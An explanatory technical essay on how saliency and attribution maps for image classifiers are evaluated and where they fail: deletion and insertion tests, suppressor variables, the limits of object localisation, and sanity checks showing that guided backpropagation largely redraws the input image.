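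A map's zero point matters when the map is used to explain a prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, hides random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which that pixel was visible. In the photograph of two dogs, suppose that each dog and the background are independently visible half of the time, and that the model outputs the larger of its detection scores for the two dogs. Each dog gets a value of 1, because the score is 1 whenever that dog is visible. The background gets 0.75, because at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the versions that show the background. The background has no effect on this model, so a user has to read 0.75 as zero.

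A region can also affect the output without containing any information about the class. Suppose a classifier subtracts the background's brightness from the object's to cancel out differences in lighting. The background's brightness doesn't indicate whether the object is a boat, but changing it changes the score. An explanation of the output therefore has to include the background, but a user would be mistaken to take the background as evidence for "boat".

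### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu?

An explanation also needs a stated comparison. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes, such as "why dog?".

These questions can have different correct maps even for one model and one photograph. Suppose a general dog shape adds 3 to the scores of both breeds, and blue eyes add 2 to the score for "husky" only. The scores are then 5 for "husky" and 3 for "shih-tzu". A map of the husky score assigns 3 to the body and 2 to the eyes. But the two scores differ by 2, all of which comes from the eyes. The softmax makes the husky $e^{5}/e^{3} = e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the shih-tzu, and this ratio would be the same without the 3 points for the body.

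The map that peaks on the body is therefore correct for "why husky?" but wrong for "why husky and not shih-tzu?". With CAM, a user can get the comparison by subtracting one class's map from the other's, because each map sums to its class score, up to a constant factor. Someone locating the dog needs a map that covers both the body and the eyes, whichever classes are being compared.

Elisha and colleagues designed four tests for such questions. Each test blacks out the highest-ranked parts of the image in steps, from 10% to 90%, and measures how the relevant probabilities change. When the question compares two classes, the test measures how far the rival's probability exceeds that of the class being explained. The ranking of methods depended on the question. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did better than integrated gradients on comparisons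 between two classes (15.9 against 13.5) but worse on the ordinary deletion test, where lower is better (20.3 against 18.5). The researchers had adapted the methods to each question, which may explain some of this reversal.

They also found higher scores for questions about groups than about single classes, and concluded that groups are easier to explain. The tests use different formulas, so the higher scores are weak evidence for this.

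### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that use no human annotations. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed fill value, such as grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability of the class.
4. Replace the next pixels in the ranking and repeat until none are left.
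5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability dropped early. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good, because a few pixels were enough to bring the probability back up.

The two tests can favour different maps because one measures dependence under removal and the other measures sufficiency. Suppose an image shows two dogs, the model detects a dog only if both its head and its body are visible, and the score is 1 if at least one dog is complete. Map A ranks the left head first, then the left body, right head and right body. Map B ranks the left head first, then the right head, left body and right body. Both maps rank the background last.

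| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deletion, map B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Map B does better on the deletion test because removing the two heads leaves neither dog complete, while Map A does better on the insertion test because its first two parts make one complete dog. No ordering of the parts can be best on both tests. The two maps are equally good for finding the dogs because both rank every part of the dogs above the background.

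Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results for real networks, and took this as a sign that the tests may not measure faithfulness. But the example with the dogs suggests that we should expect some disagreement even when both tests work perfectly, because a region can be sufficient without being necessary.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels' values. If a map gives one dog 1 and the other 0.9, changing the 0.9 to 0.01 doesn't alter the map's result as long as the order stays the same. The tests therefore can't show whether the shares of the score are right, or whether a region with no effect has a value of zero. They would not detect the background value of 0.75 in the RISE example.

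### Images unlike any in training

After a few steps of deletion, the photograph has flat patches with sharp edges. The network never saw such images in training, so its output may change because the picture looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored on a plain background, which a classifier may label as a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges. They don't blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

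The choice of fill value can decide the result. Suppose the score for "night" is 1 minus the average brightness of the sky. In a photograph with a completely black sky, which has a brightness of 0, the score is 1 and depends entirely on the sky.

| Fill value for the sky | Score after filling | Apparent effect of the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | 1 |

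Filling a black sky with black changes nothing, so the sky appears irrelevant. Integrated gradients with a black starting image have the same problem, because they multiply the average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the starting image, which is zero where the sky is black.

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by retraining the network on images with missing pixels. Nielsen and colleagues object that this tests the map on a different model from the one it was meant to explain. They instead leave all the pixels in place and add a small multiple of the map to the image. The more this lowers the model's accuracy, the more faithful they consider the map. This avoids grey patches, but it assumes another definition of dependence. For a small step of a given size, the gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest, so the test favours gradient maps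 almost by design, and plain gradients did come out best.

There is also evidence that the problem is less severe than it sounds. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blurring, noise and other fills instead of black, and report the same trends for all of them. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) say that image networks usually still work well when part of the image is hidden, but they found that the type of fill can matter.

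Gupta and colleagues found a more serious problem with sufficiency. Their network classified a small photograph as "bird" with a probability of at least 0.99, and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. They then searched for the mask that best supported "frog", filling the hidden parts of the photograph with pixels from a random image. In the insertion test, which filled the hidden parts with grey instead, this mask gave "frog" an average probability of about 0.71. The full photograph had given the network practically no evidence for "frog", so some of the evidence must have come from the pattern of grey pixels.

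So keeping a region and getting the same answer does not prove that the region produced the original answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second condition, soundness, which requires a map's insertion score for every label to stay close to the probability that the network gave that label on the full image. In one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67. One method's map had an insertion score of 0.65 for "desk", which is close, but another's scored 0.43, which is too low. The frog mask fails because its score is far too high. Checking soundness requires a map for each label the user wants to check, including labels the network rejected.

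### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

A better test cannot make up for the wrong kind of map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this family have two properties. They are complete, which means that the values in a map add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image:

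$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_{\text{baseline}})].$$

They are also linear. If a model's output is the sum of several simpler functions, the method's map for the model is the sum of its maps for those functions.

The theorem concerns a user who looks at such a map and answers a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the image. It states that for any rule the user follows, the worst-case chances of recognising a "yes" and of recognising a "no" add up to at most 1. Random guessing also achieves a sum of 1.

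The result requires a moderately rich class of models, which essentially means that a model's behaviour can be changed away from the image while staying fixed near it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The question must also concern the model's behaviour near the image. A user who only wants the total difference from the baseline can add up the map's values.

An example with one input shows why the result holds. Let the input be the brightness of a region, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.5 in the photograph. In model A, the score equals the brightness. In model B, the score rises to 0.75 at a brightness of 0.25 and then falls steadily, reaching 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5. Both models have a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the photograph, so any complete method must give the single input a value of 0.5 in both cases. But brightening the region to 0.6 raises the score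 to 0.6 in model A and lowers it to 0.4 in model B. Because the two maps are identical, a user cannot work out from the map which will happen, whatever rule they use to read it.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of question:

- How does the output respond to a small change in this feature?
- Which change would lead to a different decision? This is known as recourse, and it matters to someone whose loan application a model has rejected.
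- Does the model rely on a spurious feature, such as the rails under a train?

The last of these is one of the main reasons people look at attribution maps. The theorem means that the methods' two properties cannot guarantee success, though the methods may still succeed on some networks. In the researchers' tests on images, however, the methods often performed close to random guessing.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example they are 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is correct for small changes. They may still mislead about large ones, since a score can rise and then fall. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether brightening a region raises the score, the user can brighten it by several amounts and record the score each time.

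### Scoring human gaze as an explanation

If plausible maps were generally faithful, maps of where people look should do well on the deletion and insertion tests. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eye-tracking data. For image classification, the study used 144 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. The gaze maps came from people who named the object in each photograph and from people who explained why the photograph belonged to its class.

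Both kinds of gaze map were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps for both networks. Gaze maps from people explaining their answer were more faithful than those from people naming the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look at just enough to name an object, but take in more of the relevant features when they have to explain their answer.

The results were different for object detectors. The researchers recorded where people looked as they searched for vehicles in photographs of traffic, and tested the resulting gaze maps on two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. The gaze maps mostly scored higher than the existing attribution maps, even though the viewers knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The exception was the deletion test on Faster R-CNN, where Liu and colleagues think the fragmented attribution maps distorted the scores.

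They take this as a sign that detectors may use information similarly to people. A simpler explanation is that a detector has to place a box around each vehicle, so its output depends heavily on the pixels there, which is also where people look. The detectors' attribution maps were also easy to outperform because they had grid patterns and scattered noise.

Liu and colleagues then built a method with eight adjustable parameters and tuned it to make attribution maps resemble human gaze. For the classifiers, the tuning made the maps more plausible but slightly less faithful in most cases. For the detectors, it improved both plausibility and faithfulness, again except for deletion on Faster R-CNN. But even for the detectors, an individual map's resemblance to human gaze was a poor indicator of its faithfulness. Across images, resemblance had a correlation with the insertion score of 0.18 for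 YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and its correlation with the deletion score was indistinguishable from zero.

A gaze map also can't change with the model, so the same map would have to explain ResNet-50, Xception and a network with random weights. Its good scores on the detectors show that people and detectors depend on similar regions in those photographs, but the map wouldn't show if a new detector depended on something else.

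### Where the model looked and what it saw

Even a perfectly faithful map gives only locations. As Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user what the network does with it. She accepts that a map can help show which parts the network ignores.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues recommend networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and display the comparisons, so that the user can see how the network uses each part. Jacovi and Goldberg would want evidence for this as well, because they think researchers have to test any claim that such a design is interpretable, just as they would test a heat map.

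Suppose two classifiers recognise trains entirely from the strip of ground with the tracks. One responds to the parallel lines of the rails and the other to the brown colour of the gravel. The correct map is the same for both, but the classifiers will make different mistakes. The first might label an empty tram line as a train, and the second might do the same with a ploughed field. To tell them apart, a user would have to change the colour of the gravel but not the rails, and see whether the score for "train" drops.

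## Why an accurate explanation can miss the object

A map can describe exactly what a classifier's output depended on and still be a poor guide to where the object is. The classifier may have used only part of the object, its surroundings, or even a region that carries no information about the class. In each case the map is accurate, so a more faithful attribution method would not help someone find the object.

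### A beak instead of a bird

Training rewards a classifier for telling its classes apart, which rarely requires the whole object. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two species of gull that differ only in beak colour. The body and wings can't help, so a correct map for either species covers only the beak. If the task were to tell gulls from aeroplanes, the feathers would also help and a correct map could include them, even though the gull's outline is the same in both tasks.

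A network may also ignore useful parts. Networks learn by reducing a loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes, and the beak puts the correct class 7 points ahead, while the body could add 3 more.

| Evidence the network uses | Lead in score | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
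| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Body only | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Beak only | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| Beak and body | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Learning to use the body reduces the loss by 0.64 if the network has no other evidence, but by less than 0.001 if it already uses the beak. Real networks learn many features at once, so the difference is less sharp, but once part of the bird is enough, training does little to make the network use the rest.

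Draelos and Carin measured how well a map outlines objects when it accounts exactly for the network's score. If a network's last step is a single weighted sum of its final feature maps, HiResCAM's values are the terms of that sum, so the map shows how much each grid cell added to the score. They tested two such networks on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Even with the best threshold for each class, HiResCAM's average IoU with the object masks was only 0.29 on both networks. Class averages ranged from about 0.12 for chairs to 0.46 for buses. Grad-CAM, which isn't guaranteed to show each cell's contribution exactly on these networks, did slightly better overall, with averages of 0.29 and 0.32.

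Different kinds of mismatch can produce an IoU of 0.29. A map that covers 29% of the object and no background has this IoU, but so does a map that covers the whole object and an area of background about two and a half times the object's size. Draelos and Carin think the networks used the background and related objects to some extent. That is likely, but partial coverage of the object and the coarse grid would also lower the IoU.

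### Water can be better evidence than feet

Choe and colleagues explain the problem with surroundings by rewriting CAM as a classifier of small patches. A network built for CAM averages each feature map before it applies the class weights, but it would get the same score by doing these steps in the opposite order:

$$\sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\left(\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y).$$

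Here $N$ is the number of grid cells, and the other symbols are the same as in the CAM formula. The right-hand side is the average of the cells' individual scores for the class. Since each cell responds to one patch of the image, the network is in effect a patch classifier applied at every position.

Training compares only the average of the patch scores with the image's label, so a patch of water in a photograph labelled "duck" counts as an example of "duck" as much as a patch of feathers does. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning, because one label covers a collection of examples.

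Choe and colleagues then ask what a perfect patch classifier could achieve. They assume that every patch shows one of a limited number of cues, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. They also assume that the classifier knows, for each cue, the true probability that a patch showing it comes from an image labelled "duck". Their Lemma 3.2 states that some threshold on these probabilities reproduces the object's mask exactly if and only if

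$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{object cue})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{background cue})} \ge 1$$

for every pair of an object cue and a background cue.

The proof is short. If every object cue has a higher probability than every background cue, a threshold between the weakest object cue and the strongest background cue separates them. Conversely, if a threshold works, every object cue lies on or above it and every background cue lies below it, so no background cue can have the higher probability. (The lemma assumes continuous probabilities, which makes ties negligible. With only a handful of cues, the ratio has to be greater than 1.)

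Suppose p(duck | head) is 0.95, p(duck | feet) is 0.5 and p(duck | water) is 0.7. The probability is lowest for feet because other water birds have similar feet, and because ducks in photographs are often swimming with their feet out of sight.

| Threshold | Cues kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | head, feet, water | includes the water |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | head, water | includes the water and misses the feet |
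| Above 0.7, up to 0.95 | head | misses the feet |

No threshold keeps the feet and drops the water, because the ratio for that pair is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The map still describes the evidence correctly, since anyone guessing the label from a single patch of these photographs should be more confident of "duck" after seeing water than after seeing feet. Since the lemma already assumes perfect probabilities, a better classifier of the same kind would not solve the problem.

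Different training photographs could remove the water from the map. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 patches of water, of which 700 come from duck images. If a researcher adds images without ducks that contain another 1,000 patches of water, the probability of "duck" given water falls from 700/1,000 to 700/2,000, or 0.35. A threshold of 0.4 then keeps the head and the feet and drops the water. More than 750 extra patches would be enough, provided the new images don't also contain duck-like feet. Photographs of geese on a lake, for example, would lower the probability of "duck" given feet as well.

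Choe and colleagues also suggest collecting duck images in which the feet take up more space than the water. If 50 of 100 patches showing feet come from duck images, adding 67 from duck close-ups without water would raise the probability of "duck" given feet from 0.5 to just over 0.7. They leave both remedies to future research.

Either remedy requires retraining, after which a good classifier would rely less on water relative to feet. Its map could then outline the duck better and also correctly explain the new prediction. Kolesnikov and Lampert instead deleted the distractors from their maps, while their network continued to use the water.

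The lemma concerns reproducing the mask exactly, so breaking its condition may do little harm. Suppose the duck's body has a probability of 0.9 and the feet make up 3% of the duck. A threshold of 0.8 then misses only the feet, and the IoU is 0.97. The harm is serious when much of the object is weaker evidence than the background.

The lemma also applies only to methods that score each patch by its association with the label. A method that follows the duck's contour, or was trained on masks of other objects, could still include the feet. Real patches are also less distinct than Choe and colleagues' cues, because a grid cell over the water in a deep network may respond to a large area that includes part of the duck.

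### A region with no information about the class

Water makes "duck" more likely, but a classifier can also depend on a region that reveals nothing about the class, as in the earlier example of a classifier that subtracts the background's brightness from the object's. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) used suppressors to show how the weights of even a simple linear model can mislead.

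Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the patch where a boat may appear and $x_2$ the brightness of a patch of background. Then

$$x_1 = \text{object signal} + \text{lighting}, \qquad x_2 = \text{lighting}.$$

Suppose the object signal is 1 with a boat and 0 without one, the lighting is 2 on a dull day and 3 on a bright one, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Photograph | Boat | Lighting | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
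|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The background patch alone can't show whether a boat is present, because each of its values occurs once with a boat and once without. The boat patch alone is ambiguous, because a value of 3 can mean a boat on a dull day or no boat on a bright one. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which correctly shows whether a boat is present in every case.

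A gradient map of this model has the value 1 on the boat patch and −1 on the background, so the two patches are equally important apart from the sign. If the background reflected only half of the light, the model would have to multiply the background's brightness by −2 to cancel the lighting, and the background would get the larger weight.

Discarding negative values would not reliably remove the background from the map either. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a formula for the Shapley values of a linear model when the method replaces hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones. To get an input's Shapley value, subtract the input's average from its actual value and multiply the result by its weight. The averages are 3 for the boat patch and 2.5 for the background. In photograph 1, the boat patch therefore gets 1 × (3 − 3) = 0 and the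 background gets −1 × (2 − 2.5) = 0.5.

So the map falls entirely on the background, with nothing on the boat. It still accurately explains why the score was above its average of 0.5, because the boat patch was no brighter than usual and the background was darker than usual.

### Is it an error to mark a suppressor?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that a map should not mark the background in this example. It proposes the statistical association property, under which a method gives an input a non-zero value only if the input is associated with what the model is trained to predict. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values lack this property.

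Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) point out that people use maps to draw conclusions about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

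Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or using the attribute to remove the effect of sex from another input.

Wilming and colleagues also tested the problem on synthetic images built from a pattern related to the class, a distractor pattern unrelated to it, and noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied methods including layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP. Most of the methods could not distinguish the pixels related to the class from the suppressors.

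The linear activation pattern from the 2014 paper is one method that can. It measures how each input varies with the model's output across many images. In the four photographs, the covariance with the output is 0.25 for the boat patch and 0 for the background, so the pattern marks only the boat. But it gives one map for the whole model instead of one for each photograph. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal to extend the idea to single images and non-linear models. PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the model around the image.

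Other researchers want a map to show whatever the model used. Draelos and Carin define the goal of an explanation this way, and Chen and colleagues call such explanations "true to the model". Neither paper discusses suppressors by name, but by their standard, a map that leaves out the background in the boat example would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between Shapley values that are true to the model and values that spread credit across correlated features, which they call "true to the data", depends on the application. They tested two applications. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced them one after another with the average, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the values that were true to the model. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes,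 and the values that were true to the data identified more of the 40.

However, being true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense doesn't solve the suppressor problem. Their second version fills in hidden inputs from photographs that match the visible ones. In photograph 1, knowing that the boat patch is 3 leaves photographs 1 and 2, and knowing that the background is 2 leaves photographs 1 and 4. The average score is 0.5 in both cases. Knowing both patches gives a score of 1, so whichever patch comes second adds the whole 0.5. The background therefore still gets as much credit as the boat, with a Shapley value of 0.25 each.

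Part of the disagreement is about what it means to use a region. If the sun comes out and the lighting rises from 2 to 3, both patches get brighter and the score stays the same. If someone edits only the background pixels, the score changes. The output therefore depends on the background pixels but not on the lighting. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues see such cases as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. They also object that faithfulness tests favour maps that mark suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

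For someone debugging the model, the tests should favor maps that include the background. Suppose a lamp lights only the boat patch, raising $x_1$ by 1. An empty patch then gets a score of 1, and the model reports a boat that isn't there. A map that leaves out the background does not show that the model relies on comparing the two patches. But someone who wants to know what boats look like should ignore the background. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that users have different needs, and that a developer may only want to know which inputs a model uses in order to remove the others.

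The 2014 paper makes a similar distinction between a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue and a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients. The surgeon needs to know where a brain function originates, and a sensor that records only noise would point to the wrong place. The same sensor could improve the interface by letting it subtract the noise from other signals.

Neither standard produces a map of the object. The regions below differ in whether each user would want them on the map.

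| Region | The output depends on it | It is associated with the class | It is part of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | yes | yes | yes |
| Wing that the classifier ignores | no | yes | yes |
| Water around the duck | yes | yes | no |
| Background used to correct for lighting | yes | no | no |

Checking what the model relies on requires the regions with a "yes" in the second column, studying the data requires those in the third, and finding the duck requires those in the last. Removing suppressors from a map would make it match the duck more closely, but the map would still include the water.

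A marked region may also just be visually striking. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half the images of each animal, so it carried no information but could act as a suppressor where it overlapped with the animal. In the third, the training images had no watermarks.

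The networks did learn different things. Those trained with the watermark as a clue had an AUROC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the two classes) of 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The maps barely reflected the differences between networks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps responded mostly to conspicuous edges.

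The marks weren't necessarily all wrong. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on images that had one, so the watermark must have affected some of their outputs. Clark and colleagues also tested only five methods, all pixel-level, and discarded the signs of the values. Still, a mark in such a map doesn't show that the region is evidence for the class, or even that the network learned to use it as a suppressor.

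### Explanations as segmentation labels

Researchers often threshold a classifier's heat maps and use the regions as labels to train a second network to outline objects. If a map covers only a bird's belly, the second network may learn that the head and wings are background. If a boat's map includes water, the network may learn that water is part of the boat.

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a position paper from a computer vision workshop, Somani and Prasad (2025) measured both problems for a ResNet-50 classifier, using coverage, the share of the object that the map covers, and spill, the share of the map that lies outside the object. Their reference masks came from SAM 2, an earlier version of the SAM 3 model described above, rather than from human annotators. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average. LIME and SHAP often had a spill of 30% or more.

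These figures are rough. Somani and Prasad also report an average IoU of 0.70 between Grad-CAM's maps and the human masks on the same dataset. IoU cannot exceed coverage when both use the same masks and threshold, so the coverage and IoU results must come from different masks or thresholds. Draelos and Carin found an average IoU of about 0.3 for Grad-CAM on that dataset, though they used different networks.

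Grad-CAM and LIME maps also disagreed with each other, with an average IoU on PASCAL VOC that was often below 0.4. At least one of them may have been unfaithful, but the two methods measure dependence in different ways, so even faithful maps could differ.

Somani and Prasad got much better outlines by using the maps as hints instead of labels:

1. They combined several maps of each image, giving more weight to maps that were concentrated and agreed with the others.
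2. They took points from the strongest areas as foreground and points from the weakest areas as background.
3. They gave these points to SAM 2, which drew the mask.

The resulting masks had a mean IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 79.4% for DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network trained on full masks. Combining the maps raised the score by at least 5 points over the best single method. In the same comparison, an older system that combines SAM with a larger network scored 81.6%.

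They attribute the success to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend the maps, not to the quality of the maps. SAM 2 was trained on a vast number of masks, so the system avoids only the work of drawing new ones. The result supports the earlier suggestion of using a heat map's peak as a click for a SAM model. But once SAM 2 has extended a patch on the belly to the whole bird, the mask no longer shows which part the classifier used.

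Somani and Prasad accept that a map covering only a bird's belly may be faithful to the classifier. But where a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, they say the explanation's mistake becomes the segmentation network's mistake. The explanation in that case is correct about the classifier, and the error comes from using it as a label for the boat.

### Hiding the beak to widen the map

Another way to get wider maps is to change the classifier with an erasing method, such as Hide-and-Seek or ACoL. During training, Hide-and-Seek hides random regions, while ACoL hides the part that currently provides the strongest evidence.

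In the gull example, learning to use the body lowers the loss by less than 0.001 while the beak is visible, but lowers it from 0.693 to 0.049 when the beak is hidden. Hiding the beak during training therefore gives the network a much stronger training signal to use the body, provided the body helps to distinguish the classes. After training, the map for the whole bird can cover both the beak and the body.

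Other methods widen the map afterwards without changing the classifier. Draelos and Carin mention conditional random fields, statistical models that can extend a highlighted area to nearby pixels that look similar. The wider map then includes pixels that the classifier may not have used. An erasing method retrains the classifier, so its wider map can be a faithful explanation of the retrained classifier. A hospital that wants to check a classifier already in use can't learn from that map what its own classifier depends on.

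The new classifier may be better at classification itself, because one that has learned to use the body can still recognise a gull when a leaf hides its beak. But in Choe and colleagues' benchmark, neither Hide-and-Seek nor ACoL outperformed CAM overall at finding objects.

The duck example suggests one reason. Hiding the duck's head during training doesn't change how often water appears in duck photographs. With the head hidden, water (0.7) is still better evidence than feet (0.5), so erasing the head can spread the map into the lake as well as over the rest of the duck.

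## Why a map that covers the object can misreport the model

A map can cover the object and still be wrong about the prediction. This is especially likely when the map depends more on the image than on the network. An edge detector, for example, marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It outlines a bird well, but it doesn't involve a classifier, so it can't explain why a classifier predicted "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps from some popular attribution methods look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

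### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for such methods. Both remove what a network has learned and check whether its maps change.

The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. The researchers did this to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output down to those nearest the image. After each step, they computed a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact.

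The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. The researchers trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, though it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans doesn't change an explanation, the explanation doesn't depend on how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

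The first test separated the methods into three groups.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Grad-CAM | the map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | many signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | the map hardly changes |

The methods in the middle row multiply gradients by pixel values. Suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 5, 5 and 0, where 0 is the black background. If the trained network's gradients are 2, 1, −1 and 3, the products are 0, 5, −5 and 0. If the random network's gradients are −1, −2, 1 and 2, the products are 0, −10, 5 and 0. The signs have flipped, but both maps are nonzero only on the digit because the background pixels are zero. Software that displays only absolute values would show the digit in both cases. In the photographs, a bird's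 outline was still visible in these maps after several steps of randomisation.

With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit. A viewer would probably have found them convincing.

Someone who only wants to find the digit can use a method that outlines it even when the network is untrained. In Choe and colleagues' benchmark, guided backpropagation found objects almost as well as plain gradients did, although plain gradients respond strongly to the network's weights and guided backpropagation hardly responds to them. The benchmark doesn't measure that difference.

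### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had explained this behaviour a few months earlier in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In most of these networks, each filter's output goes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A method that computes the ordinary gradient works back from the class score to the pixels and ignores any filter whose output the ReLU set to zero. Guided backpropagation also ignores filters for which the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. It therefore uses only filters that were active and counted in favour of the class.

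This rule can reproduce the image even when the image has no effect on the score. Suppose, for example, that a patch has two pixels, the first brighter than average (1) and the second darker (−1). The network has four filters, with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Only the first and last filters are active on this patch, and each outputs 1.

Now suppose the network has two copies of every filter. The score for "boat" adds the outputs of the first copies and subtracts those of the second, while the score for "train" does the opposite. The copies cancel, so both scores are 0 for any patch. The ordinary gradient is correctly 0 for both pixels.

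For "boat", guided backpropagation ignores the second copies, because their signals are negative, and adds the weights of the active first copies:

$$(1, 0) + (0, -1) = (1, -1).$$

This is the patch itself. For "train", it ignores the first copies and gets the same result from the second copies. (With only four filters, the method would recover just the signs of most other patches. Filters pointing in many directions would also recover the proportions.)

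Nie and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one layer of random filters. With enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. The filters that are active on a patch of the image are those that resemble it, so their average resembles it too. The class determines which active filters the method keeps, but with many random filters, any large selection has about the same average. The ordinary gradient mixes positive and negative signals, and for a random network the result is noise.

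The number of filters required is realistic because each filter covers only a small patch. The researchers estimate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They also extend the argument to deeper random networks.

Trained filters aren't random, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. They may not respond to some patches, and the method then recovers only part of the image. But VGG-16, a trained network, showed the same behaviour. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation maps for several randomly chosen classes were almost identical, while the gradient maps changed greatly from class to class. A map that is the same for every class can't explain why the network scored one class above the others.

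### Objections to the randomisation tests

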